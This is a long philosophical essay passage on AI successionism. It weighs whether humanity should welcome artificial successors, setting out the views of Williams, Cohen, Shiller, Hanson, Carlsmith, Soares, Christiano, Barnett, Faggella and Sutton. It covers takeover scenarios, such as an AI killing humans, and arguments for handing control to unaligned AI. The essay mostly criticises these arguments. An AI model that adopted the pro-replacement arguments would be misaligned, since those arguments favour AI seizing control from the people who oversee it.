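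Trust is another obstacle. Ord distinguishes trusting that the other party will keep the bargain from trusting that they wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Penalties or money held by a third party can help enforce a promise, and Forethought expects that very advanced AI could make contracts nearly unbreakable. It is much harder to know what someone would have done without the deal. A group that cares little about distant galaxies could pretend it was about to fill them with theatres, and demand a lot in return for leaving them to the hedonists.

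The most dangerous failures involve threats. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her what she wants. Hedonists are especially easy to threaten, because anyone who can make dolorium can harm what they care about. A reader of Shulman's post argued that hedonium and dolorium are likely to appear in the same futures, since nobody would bother to threaten a galaxy whose inhabitants didn't care about dolorium.

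Suppose someone carries out such a threat, and 1% of the universe changes from hedonium to dolorium. The hedonist's score falls from 0.99 to 0.97 if pain and pleasure weigh the same per joule, and to −0.02 if pain weighs 100 times as much. The pluralist may lose more. If she thinks bad things level off in the same way as good things, and totals the two separately, 200 million galaxies of dolorium cancel out her 200 million galaxies of varied civilizations, and her score is 0.

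The division of power matters too. If a few people control everything, perhaps none of them will be a hedonist, or none will care about friendship. A majority could also ban hedonium as a waste of stars, even though allowing it somewhere would take almost nothing away from them. People may need to bargain early, while a small share of the universe can still satisfy what they want. But Forethought also warns that early decisions could become permanent and rule out the best futures before anyone has understood them.

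Finally, a trade can satisfy both parties but be terrible for everyone else. Ord sets this problem aside at first, but it matters for any test that requires several idealizations to agree. The 99% universe leaves almost nothing for a linear view that values only scientific discovery. If the universe is divided equally among ten linear views that value incompatible things, each scores 0.1, which is too low for endorsement at t = 0.5. But a thousand views that level off as quickly as the pluralist's could each get 20 million galaxies and score about 0.95.

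## Do successors have to be human or descended from humans?

People who agree to divide the universe between hedonium and varied civilizations still have to decide who will live in those civilizations. Someone who wants the future to belong to "us" may mean that its inhabitants should be human, come from us, or share our values. A future can meet any one of these conditions without meeting all three.

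| Future | Human | Comes from us | Shares our core values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-grandchildren much like us | yes | yes | yes |
| Descendants who torture for fun | yes | yes | no |
| Uploads who are still kind and curious | disputed | yes | yes |
| Kind artificial people whom we design | no | yes | yes |
| Machines we build that want only paperclips | no | yes | no |
| Kind aliens who settle here after we die out | no | no | yes |

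Even people who would welcome the end of our species disagree about whether our successors must come from us. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox's definition of AI successionists, who think AI is our rightful heir and we should hand over the world to it even if we go extinct. Torres, a critic, complains that the label hides another view, common in Silicon Valley, that posthumans should take over from our species but should be transformed versions of us. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports a dinner there at which the host told his guests that they were the last humans who would need to think about having biological children, because people could upload themselves instead. He didn't mind if his successors weren't human, as long as they came from him.

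### Why people might favour their own species

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends favouring humans in his posthumous 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*. Other philosophers had compared this preference to racism. Williams replies that the universe has no point of view from which humans matter or fail to matter, so our concern for each other doesn't need support from one. He adds that people understand "she's a human being" as a reason without further explanation, whereas racists rarely rely on "he's white" alone and usually add false claims about intelligence or character.

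Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that our part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. He thinks humans could reasonably resist them, much as members of a culture can resist outsiders who want to abolish it, and that the only question left at that point may be which side you are on.

The story appeals to the fear of death as well as to loyalty to the species. Suppose the aliens only asked us to stop having children. They would look after the last of us well, then fill the Earth with people who are better friends, parents and musicians than we are. Many people would still refuse, but probably with less confidence.

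G. A. Cohen gives a different reason in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He distinguishes caring about a valuable thing from caring about how much value it has. Someone who cares only about the amount of value should melt down a good bronze statue whenever she can cast a slightly better one from the metal, while someone who cares about the statue itself will keep it unless the gain is large. Cohen thinks most of us have this bias towards existing valuable things, and that it is reasonable.

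His bias gives us some reason to keep humanity going even if we could design a better species. One could object that future humans don't exist yet, so we can conserve only the people now alive. But a forest outlasts its trees, and people who love an old forest want it to keep growing new ones. A conservative about humanity doesn't need humans in every galaxy, just as people who love a forest don't need it to cover the whole planet.

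Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) is about how our present lives depend on people who will live after us. He asks us to imagine living out our normal lives knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He also considers the case in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where nobody dies early but nobody can have children. He thinks that in either case people would lose interest in many of the things they now do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, and perhaps even in reading and good food. Harry Frankfurt, in a comment in the same book, argues that many things we enjoy, such as music, would keep their value for us.

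Even if Scheffler is only partly right, our successors may not have to be human. A cancer researcher's work loses its point if her successors have no cells. But a historian or a composer could keep working if someone will later want to read history or listen to music. Artificial people might want to do so more than humans who had lost interest in both.

### Mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the American roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that computers would overtake the human brain in about forty years and then improve themselves. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while, but the machines would eventually leave, as children do, and we would fade out like old parents. Moravec welcomed this. In a 1995 interview with Wired, he said that we have Stone Age brains but live in cities of millions of strangers, and that we could build "robot children" better suited to these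 conditions.

He still held this view in 2026. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that he told an interviewer that no species lasts forever and that our replacement would be a natural change of generations, though it might involve an Oedipal conflict. He also admitted that he had been wrong to expect engineers to write advanced AIs as modular programs with chosen functions. Today's neural networks instead develop their abilities from data, which makes them harder for people to control.

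This admission weakens the comparison with children. Parents don't write their children's values either, but children are born with brains that evolved to learn affection and fairness from other people. A neural network lacks this evolved disposition, and might learn how people talk about affection without caring about anyone.

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for replacement without relying on any family tie. He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes that we could fairly easily leave out vices such as cruelty and prejudice.

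Shiller then starts from a principle many people accept, that we shouldn't make ourselves better off if this lowers the welfare of future generations far more. This applies to warming the climate, for example, even if our choice also changes which people are born. He argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept a duty to benefit future generations greatly when we would sacrifice little. Because our choices affect who will exist, we can rarely make any particular future person better or worse off. Usually we can only choose between bringing about one group with better lives and another with worse ones, so a duty to avoid choosing the worse lives looks very like a duty to choose the better ones.

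Human lives are far from ideal, because we age, fall ill and treat each other badly, and feeding us takes up a large part of the Earth's surface. Shiller concludes that if artificial people could live better on the same resources, the good and decent thing would be to let our species end and leave the resources to them. He grants that a sceptic may instead take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

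Shiller also considers the objection that imperfections may give human lives depth. He replies that designers could give artificial people whatever imperfections were good for them, and that it would be odd if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. To the objection that doctors might one day perfect humans, he replies that it would probably be easier to create new people from scratch, and that human bodies would still need farmland. To people who value humans for the sake of diversity, he replies that artificial people could be far more varied, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

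This last concession matters more than Shiller suggests. His argument for ending our species depends on humans and artificial people competing for the same resources, as they might on a crowded Earth. If our descendants can reach 20 billion galaxies, leaving one planet to humans would use almost none of the available resources and could satisfy both Cohen and Shiller.

A judge who prefers humans could also count human lives for more. Suppose the resources needed for one human could support ten artificial people, each with a life twice as good, and the judge multiplies the value of each human life by *m*. An all-artificial future then has 20 units of value for every *m* units in an all-human future. If these are the only two options, they score as follows.

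| Weight of a human life (*m*) | All-human future | All-artificial future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

So a judge can strongly prefer humans and still endorse the artificial future. At t = 0.5, she does not endorse it only if she values a human life more than 40 times as much as an equally good artificial one.

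Many parents would save their own child before forty strangers, but few of them would say that this choice makes the world forty times better, so it may not show that such weights are realistic. Their partiality is about what they owe to someone they already love. It is harder to owe such a thing to humans who might be born in a million years instead of someone else. Williams's loyalty may therefore give people a good reason to refuse to step aside, without giving them a reason to score the artificial future low.

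### Would human descendants be any closer to us?

Hanson, who modelled the race to colonize space, thinks people would fear their biological descendants too if they saw them clearly. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* argues that human cultures vary enormously and have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy, a rate that may become more than 50 times faster within about a century. Our biological descendants would then soon have values very different from ours, perhaps while we were still alive and less powerful than they were. Hanson imagines a decade with as much cultural change as a thousand years bring now, when a woman of forty might find her children's values as foreign as a medieval peasant would find ours. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) attributes hostility to AIs partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

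He also claims that AIs are literally our descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he uses "genes" for whatever in us shapes our descendants' behaviour, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says we are now giving AIs our laughter, friendship, music and law, which they will tend to pass on to the AIs they build. He compares people who want to stop this to people who would ban leaving Earth because the settlers' descendants might one day outnumber those who stayed.

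*Who Are Your "Descendants"?* extends the word "descendants" to novels that influence later writers, and even to pebbles that move because someone kicked another pebble into them. Hanson agrees that pebbles are poor descendants, since they share so little with us and soon stop. A reader objected that people care about their biological children because of instinct and tradition, and that calling machines descendants gives nobody a reason to care about them.

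Hanson's other reason is that natural selection favours creatures who indulge their descendants, however strange those descendants are. This may explain why such instincts spread, but an instinct can spread without being good, as with the locusts. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* quotes another of his essays, which describes a person who sees anything in herself as a random error if it won't help her descendants be selected. His argument should persuade her, but most people would regard their love of an old song as part of who they are, whether or not it helps anyone reproduce.

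Under Hanson's broad definition, how much something counts as our descendant depends largely on what it has inherited from us. Inherited values such as friendship and liberty are what would make most people welcome AIs. Someone who finds these values attractive therefore has the same reason to welcome the kind aliens, who aren't descended from anyone on Earth.

Carlsmith replies to Hanson in the essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He accepts that people have often mistaken difference for danger, but argues that some differences are dangerous. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, it is reasonable to want to limit Bob's power. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have roughly human values. He also thinks Hanson takes it for granted that laws will keep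 protecting humans if AIs have most of the hard power.

Carlsmith is more interested in the claim that human values will drift anyway. Suppose that even without AI, our descendants would create a world that we would find worthless on reflection. That would be a reason to try to influence human descendants' values as well, but it would not make the machines' values any better.

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't keep later generations Greek. Carlsmith answers that even beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them from having those values. We should ask whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they failed to control us. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if someone explained to him why slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values. If he is right, Aristotle might be horrified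 by us even after reflection, and it is unclear why we should be content to be in his position.

People can influence future values without brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder towards a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has tampered with Sally's mind, because she never exists. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling the values of later people, and thinks those who want to control the values of AIs should feel uneasy too.

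Hanson has a good case for judging human and artificial descendants by the same standard. Whether they would meet it equally well depends on how far the values of each would drift. Human children still inherit the capacity to feel pain and a need for company, which may limit their drift in ways that don't apply to machines.

### Is a welcome for strange minds a human value?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that he would count it as a win if weird artificial or alien minds filled the future and had their own kind of fun in ways he couldn't understand. But he thinks this openness to strange minds is a value of ours, and that AIs won't share it unless someone manages to give it to them.

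In one of his parables, humans travelling through space meet the drones of an ant queen who wants to kill them and lay eggs in their corpses but isn't strong enough. The humans ask whether conscious beings don't naturally respect each other. The drones reply, "that's a you thing". The humans' affection for the queen gives her no reason to return it.

In another parable, a powerful AI burns every human and many young alien civilizations for fuel. It then fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The puppets never say the same thing twice, so the shows are very complex, but no conscious being watches them. Soares uses this story to argue against an engineer who is reassured because he values complexity and expects the AI's values to be complex.

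Soares compares wanting vanilla ice cream for yourself with wanting everyone to have ice cream that they enjoy. The second wish is more generous, but most possible minds would still lack it. So someone can not mind whether successors are human and still be strict about the successors' values.

Successors without this generosity might still live well. If the ant queen's descendants were conscious and loved their lives, a judge could give their world a fairly high score and subtract something for each people they ate. The puppet world has no such lives to count in its favor.

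In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano accepted that broad concern for others doesn't arise by default, but disputed that AIs would care so little about us that they would kill everyone. He argued that humans care slightly about weak creatures getting what they want, and that successors who cared even a trillionth as much about us as about their own projects might leave us alone and let us keep a tiny share of the universe. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Soares answered that he might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if the same money could help them learn the meaning of friendship.

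Successors who felt about us as Soares feels about fish might want to improve us beyond recognition. Christiano thought most people trying to help weaker creatures would ask them what they wanted, and stop if the creatures hated the help.

### Replacing people who are alive

Another commenter said he would give up a large fraction of his resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind at all if the future contained no chickens. Successors might feel the same way about humans, treating every living person kindly but seeing no reason for more humans to exist.

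Someone can endorse the world that such successors would create and still condemn a particular way of reaching it. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each generation could be much smaller than the last. If each were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would fall to one in about 33 generations, or some 800 years, and nobody would have to die early. He adds that the last humans would have the company of their artificial children.

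Suppose instead that the successors kill all 8 billion people in a week and then create 10^20 lives as good as the best of ours. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, the killings lower the future's score by less than one ten-billionth, too little to affect whether it passes any practical threshold. A high score therefore can't show that the killings were permissible. Similarly, a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others leaves more people alive, but nearly everyone thinks the killing is terribly wrong.

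Someone can also be glad that an outcome exists without approving of its cause. A man whose grandparents met as refugees from a war may be happy to be alive and still think everyone should have tried to prevent the war. A judge could likewise admire the successors' civilization and think people in our century should have fought to stop it from beginning as it did. Carlsmith similarly separates the problem of getting a good future from that of not killing everyone, and Hanson's comparison does less to answer the second problem. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that "all humans die" is an important difference between the AI story and ordinary cultural change. Hanson hopes older minds might retire and live off their investments, but admits this is far from certain even if their successors are human.

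Peaceful replacement also has a practical difficulty. Shiller allows that people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, and says he isn't claiming anyone should be barred from having natural ones. Some people would certainly keep having them. If a few communities like the Hutterites kept having large families while everyone else stopped, the human population would fall for a while and then grow again, and nobody could finish the replacement without force.

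## Which AI systems would be good successors?

People who would accept artificial successors still have to decide which ones. In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. A competent aligned AI is automatically a good successor, because giving it control takes none away from people. The hard cases are unaligned AIs, which have aims of their own.

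If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. To pass Christiano's test, a successor has to be worth more than that. He is thinking mainly about what the AI would do with other stars and galaxies, so an AI could pass and still treat the people on Earth badly.

Christiano's bar is lower than an endorsement threshold of 0.9. That threshold compares a future with the best one humanity could reach, while Christiano compares it with what people would actually do with an aligned AI, and they might do rather badly. If people would achieve only 40% of the best attainable value, a successor that achieved a little over 36% could pass his test.

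The threshold also falls as the risk rises. If the gamble carried a probability p of extinction, the AI would have to be worth more than 1 − p. At a risk of 60%, it would make sense to give control to an AI worth 0.5 because that would be better than the gamble, although few people would call it a good successor.

Christiano guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to align it. If we would otherwise count such an AI as worthless, it is worth 0.25 on average, far below the bar. He was very unsure, and thought that more reflection could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. Like MacAskill's estimate of the future's value, this average could mean that all unaligned AIs are mediocre, or that about one in four is nearly perfect and the rest are worthless. In the second case, knowing which AIs were nearly perfect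 would be extremely useful, and Christiano's best guess was that this is the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

Christiano's readers disagreed about what belongs at the bottom of the scale. One thought a universe of paperclips would be "not really that bad", because our civilization would have left a permanent mark and because he expected his own descendants in a million years to have values almost as ridiculous. Christiano replied that this view is rare. Even someone who put paperclips halfway between extinction and flourishing would have a strong reason to avoid them, and they would still fail the test. Another reader ranked paperclips below extinction, since an AI that expanded through space might displace alien civilizations that would have been worth having. A third feared that an AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of workers that felt pain.

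### Being good and wanting good

Christiano separates two properties that people easily confuse: being a moral patient, meaning that one can suffer or be wronged, and having preferences whose satisfaction we would regard as good. A conscious machine that wants only paperclips is a moral patient, even though we wouldn't regard satisfying its preferences as good. We shouldn't torture it, but its moral status is no reason to give it a galaxy's resources. Christiano worries that compassionate people will start by arguing for caring about AIs' welfare and end up, without noticing, arguing that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do.

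He thinks an AI's preferences matter much more for the long-run future than its own experiences, because whoever controls the future decides what else will exist. An AI might also create good lives by accident, if the things it wanted happened to be conscious, but he doubts this would add much value, since nobody would be trying to make those lives good. One reader replied that the future might belong to many artificial creatures with inconsistent wishes and no one in charge. In that case, most of the value would come from the creatures' own experiences, so it would matter a great deal whether they were conscious.

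Many people expect to like whatever AI descendants do. Christiano suspects that they are picturing children, who grow up and make strange new art. He thinks it would be just as accurate to picture a corporation, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe doing "its weird-AI-analog of maximizing profit". Companies, like AIs, exist because somebody wanted useful work from them. Christiano admits the comparison is imperfect. PepsiCo has human staff with lives outside work, and courts can fine it. Its automated descendant might have no such staff and answer to no courts, which makes the corporate future look worse.

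Engineers will also be able to optimize AIs to seem sympathetic. An automated PepsiCo might then be better than any human at seeming human, and people who doubted that it deserved the universe would look like moral monsters. Christiano accepts that people could make the opposite mistake, since they have often treated creatures that deserved sympathy terribly. He wants people to act kindly while they are uncertain, and to find out what kind of minds they have built before giving anything away.

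### An AI as a kind of alien

Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling, and applies it even to strangers who can offer him nothing in return. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth cheat the people of Alpha Centauri, for the same reasons he would object to one country cheating another. If aligning AI is difficult, he suggests, our relation to an unaligned AI may be like our relation to aliens, except that we have all the power because we got here first. A good cosmic citizen might rather hand control to an utterly alien AI than keep control and risk extinction.

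The argument would be strongest if the AI were as likely as we are to be decent, as though both had been drawn from the same pool of possible civilizations. We have little reason to believe this about an AI that a company has trained to do office work. Christiano describes an AI that would come close. Engineers simulate the Earth, restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilization slightly less advanced than ours. Then they show its members the real world and give them control. Because these people run on computers, they might think a thousand times faster than we do, and no ecological disaster could kill them. They would also have a better chance of aligning their own AIs, because those AIs wouldn't think so much faster than they did.

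Christiano calls this plan implausible and hideously intractable, but useful as a thought experiment. If every civilization followed it, each would give up its own planet and receive another from the civilization simulating it. He thinks this would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilizations would keep their own planet and accept a second one. So the engineers should test the simulated people first, and hand over control only to those who would do the same for others. If one civilization in ten passed, the engineers would need to simulate ten times as many on average.

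Readers pointed out difficulties with Christiano's test. A civilization that would give its planet to anyone is no better than a random one, so the testers need one that checks whether its own successors are nice and whether those successors would check theirs. Each simulated world also has less computing power than the world that runs it, so a complete simulation could pass control only to ever smaller civilizations. The testers would instead have to predict what the simulated people would do, and one reader thought this might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that anyone who could rerun evolution could also observe the simulated people in thousands of different situations.

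"Nice" also has a narrow meaning here, describing only how a civilization treats rivals for control of the universe. A society could make the exchange honourably and still be cruel to its own children or animals, so the testers would need to look at more than how it treats rivals.

A selfish civilization might have a reason to take part, because its members can't be sure that they are the ones running the test. They might be inside it. Suppose they put the probability of this at q. Control by their own civilization is worth 1 to them, and control by the people they are simulating is worth w. If they are outside, handing over control is worth w and the gamble is worth 0.9. If they are inside, handing over control passes the test and wins them a universe, worth 1, while taking the gamble fails the test and wins nothing. They do better by handing over control when

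(1 − q) × w + q > 0.9 × (1 − q)

q > (0.9 − w) / (1.9 − w)

If they care nothing for the simulated people, q has to be above 47%. That threshold is 29% if w is 0.5 and 9% if w is 0.8. So this argument makes little difference to someone who thinks it very unlikely that we live in a test, unless the successors are already almost good enough without it.

Christiano added that the exchange is directly supported by updateless decision theory, under which agents choose the policy that would have looked best before they learned which position they occupy. One reader distinguished successors that are good because of what they do here from those that are good "indirectly", because our willingness to hand over control is correlated with aligned AIs gaining control somewhere else. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind, but he also called the whole idea completely insane.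 Most idealizations of present values would probably give it little weight, if only because it depends so much on civilizations that nobody has observed.

### Keeping the choice open

Christiano still doesn't think people should build an unaligned AI if they can avoid it. With an aligned AI, they can think for as long as they like and still hand over control later, whereas a successor with its own aims may never give control back. Suppose a proposed successor has a 70% chance of being worth 1 and a 30% chance of being worth 0, so handing over control now is worth 0.7. If people instead used an aligned AI to find out which it was, and built a future worth 0.8 if the successor turned out to be worthless, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. Waiting is worth this much only if people use the time to think and then act on what they learn.

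Christiano suggests that building a good successor might be a plausible "Plan B" if alignment proves too difficult. When he wrote, very few people had studied which AIs would qualify, and that question might be much easier or much harder than alignment.

### Barnett's utilitarian argument

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that, for a total utilitarian, an unaligned AI civilization might be about as good as a human one. Total utilitarians don't mind whose preferences are satisfied, and AIs will presumably satisfy their own whether or not these match ours. So making AIs share human preferences has no obvious value in itself, although Barnett agrees that it would clearly benefit people alive today.

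Barnett doubts that unaligned AIs are less likely to be conscious, as a utilitarian might reply. Humans and octopuses are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness isn't a rare accident. Strange goals don't rule out consciousness. A man can take conscious pleasure in a luxury wristwatch, and Barnett sees no great moral difference between this and an AI's pleasure in a paperclip. He also expects AIs that learn from human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is valuable.

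Another possible reply is that humans are more likely to create happy beings on purpose. Barnett thinks this overestimates humans. Few people are total utilitarians, and most would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with computers full of happy minds. People create conscious creatures mostly for other reasons, such as food. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families, much as they do now.

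The main objections came from commenters on his essay. One argued that Barnett had focused on the wrong source of value. Resources used deliberately to create good lives could produce far more value than the same resources used for ordinary consumption, so a small number of altruists might matter more than everybody else combined. The made-up figures in the table are based on the assumptions that deliberate use is 1,000 times as valuable as ordinary consumption and that people with aligned AI would devote 1% of their resources to creating good lives.

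| Future | Share used to create good lives | Value compared with the human future | Value compared with the best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned AI | 1% | 1 | 0.011 |
| Unaligned AIs without altruists | 0 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Unaligned AIs as altruistic as humans | 1% | 1 | 0.011 |
| Unaligned AIs more altruistic than humans | 5% | 4.6 | 0.051 |

The comparison depends on a few percentage points of altruism. Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself intensely happy for selfish reasons adds as much value as one that makes somebody else happy. The commenter replied that selfish beings have little reason to create many others. About ten billion humans could use only a tiny part of the universe to enjoy themselves, and AIs trained by present methods would probably care about causing certain outcomes in the world, not about having pleasant experiences.

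The right-hand column raises a problem for both of them. If value is proportional to resources, the human future in this example achieves about 1% of what is attainable, so an AI could pass Christiano's test even if its future fell far below an endorsement threshold of 0.5. Showing that unaligned AIs are as good as humans is therefore not enough to endorse them. It could also mean that idealized utilitarians should be unhappy with both futures.

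Another commenter defended human control with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, people today hold 1,000 of them in equal shares, and one of these is yours. If humans keep control, your values get a thousandth of the weight. If an unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, yours get a millionth on average. The commenter concluded that anyone whose values already have some influence should be reluctant to hand control to such an AI.

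Barnett replied, much as Hanson does, that each ordinary generation also takes a chance on its descendants' values, and pointed out that utilitarianism hardly existed as an explicit doctrine 500 years ago. The commenter found this less worrying, because we have much more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI.

The two also disagreed about why anyone becomes a utilitarian. Barnett thought that wanting to create many good experiences is a fairly simple aim that all sorts of minds might adopt. The commenter thought it mattered that humans feel pleasure and pain and share other people's feelings. Training adjusts current AI networks from outside, and the network doesn't receive the reward as an input, so it is unclear what would correspond to enjoying the reward. Barnett replied that utilitarians seem, anecdotally, to be more common among autistic people, who are often said to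 share others' emotions less. This is weak evidence about humans, and the commenter doubted that it shows anything about minds so unlike ours.

Neither Barnett nor the commenter could offer much more than a hunch about minds that don't exist yet. The commenter granted that alignment might be harmful by strictly utilitarian standards, but thought Barnett's essay encouraged policy conclusions that such uncertainty couldn't support.

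Barnett also rejects the argument that waiting preserves option value. Waiting keeps the choice in human hands, which he thinks is an advantage only if human choices are especially good. The people alive now will die and be replaced by their descendants in any case. But his reply is weaker outside utilitarianism. On idealizations where friendship, knowledge or fairness also matters, the toy model applies to each of these, and someone unsure which values would survive reflection has a reason to preserve the people doing the reflecting.

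### The campaign for a worthy successor

Barnett claims that replacement might not be a loss, and the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks replacement should be the goal. He calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. This test is stricter than Christiano's, which an AI can pass even if it is slightly worse than an aligned AI. A worthy successor has to be better than leaving humans in control, so it must score above 1 on Christiano's scale.

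Faggella explained the idea in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), and has since held events about it, including one in a $30 million San Francisco mansion in 2025 and a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Futurism quotes his complaint that the big AI laboratories know their work is likely to end humanity but don't discuss it because "the incentives don't permit it". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) reports that the former congressman Brad Carson told the symposium audience that AI could simply be a tool for people. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

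He was probably right about the country, and we can't judge how common the view is in the industry from people who accept an invitation to such an event. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price calls people who hold this view "cheerful apocalyptics". Some of the best-known believers have never kept it secret, though the headline suggests a large conspiracy.

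Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that we shouldn't resist. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no government or consensus runs the whole world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He added that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or to see them as strangers and be horrified.

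If all four steps are correct, they show that succession will happen, not that it will be good. Spencer's critics made the same point about the survival of the fittest. The four steps also don't show that we have no choice about what kind of AI takes over, and Christiano's test is meant to guide that choice. Sutton's advice to be proud would be right for some successors but badly wrong for others, such as an automated PepsiCo.

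Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly took a similar view in an argument with Elon Musk at a party about a decade ago. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page defended digital life as the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of being a "speciesist". Musk has said he admitted to being pro-human. These accounts come from Page's opponents. Barnett makes the same charge of speciesism against people who want to preserve the human species for its own sake.

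Someone can reject that charge without denying that artificial minds could be wonderful. *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a designed forest with climbable trees, glowing mushrooms, bears that never attack people and no mosquitoes. The post would love such a forest to exist, but not to replace all the forests we have. This is the bias towards existing valuable things that Cohen describes, and it allows a worthy successor to exist somewhere without taking over from humanity everywhere.

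In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit offered an explanation of why ideas like these spread. People who build or watch advanced AI are under strain if they believe both that it may end humanity and that they are decent people leading worthwhile lives. An ideology relieves the strain if it makes the end of humanity seem noble, natural or unavoidable, so he expects such ideologies to keep appearing and attracting followers whether or not they are true. This is a good reason to distrust the comfort they offer, but it doesn't show that they are false. Opposing beliefs can also spread for bad reasons, since people enjoy stories about heroic resistance to machines. One of the replies a reader proposed for Kulveit's side does argue against the ideologies themselves, on the grounds that people won't get the AI they want.

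### Four criteria on trial

Faggella wants a successor to be conscious and to have what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep evolving and to discover new kinds of experience and value. Christiano requires his simulated civilizations to be nice. One of his readers thought that any successor he would welcome must fundamentally share our values, whether or not anyone designed it to.

We can test each criterion on an imaginary AI that meets it but fails the other three. Suppose each of these AIs gains control of a large part of the universe.

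| Criterion | AI that meets only this one | What its future contains | Worth more than 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | The filer, which mildly enjoys sorting identical cards forever | Countless filers, all slightly pleased | No |
| Open-ended growth | The inventor, which never stops designing new things but feels nothing | Endless novelty that nobody experiences | No |
| Kindness | The nurse, an unconscious machine that only wants to give other creatures what they want | Excellent care for whoever is there | Only if somebody worth helping is left |
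| Shared values | The curator, an unconscious machine that wants the galaxies full of joy, love and discovery, by a fixed plan | Conscious people with very good lives | Quite possibly |

The filer is a moral patient, but its life has little in it that matters. A hedonist would give its future some value, though a galaxy's resources could presumably produce far more pleasure than the mild enjoyment of filing. The inventor resembles the AI that filled its galaxies with puppet shows, and only an idealization that valued complexity without experience could endorse its future.

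The nurse does much better while there are people to look after. It is close to an aligned AI, since its only aim is to help, and how good the future is depends on what its patients ask for. If they ask for slaves, it has to choose between them and the slaves, and kindness alone doesn't determine which. If the last patient dies, the nurse has no reason to do anything, so the galaxies stay empty.

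The curator is the only one that might pass without help. This supports Christiano's view that what a successor wants matters more than what it is, because the curator feels nothing and still creates billions of happy lives. But it has two serious faults. It cares about its plan and not about individuals who fall outside it, so it might clear away the present population to make room. It also never revises the plan, so any mistake about our values would last forever. Open-ended growth would let it correct such mistakes, but it might also drift away from the values that made it attractive.

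Shared values and kindness are hard to separate completely because most people value kindness. The curator shares all their values except kindness. Consciousness also belongs on the list in two ways, since a successor may itself be conscious or may want other conscious beings to exist. The curator example shows that the second can be enough.

Faggella's two traits are far from sufficient because, like balance and variety, they leave room for inventive cruelty. A conscious AI that invented a new kind of agony every century, and inflicted it on creatures made for the purpose, would have both traits, yet nobody would gladly give it control. Faggella could answer that his definition excludes this AI, because a worthy successor must be morally valuable as well as capable. But that exclusion depends on moral value, which the two traits don't tell us how to recognize.

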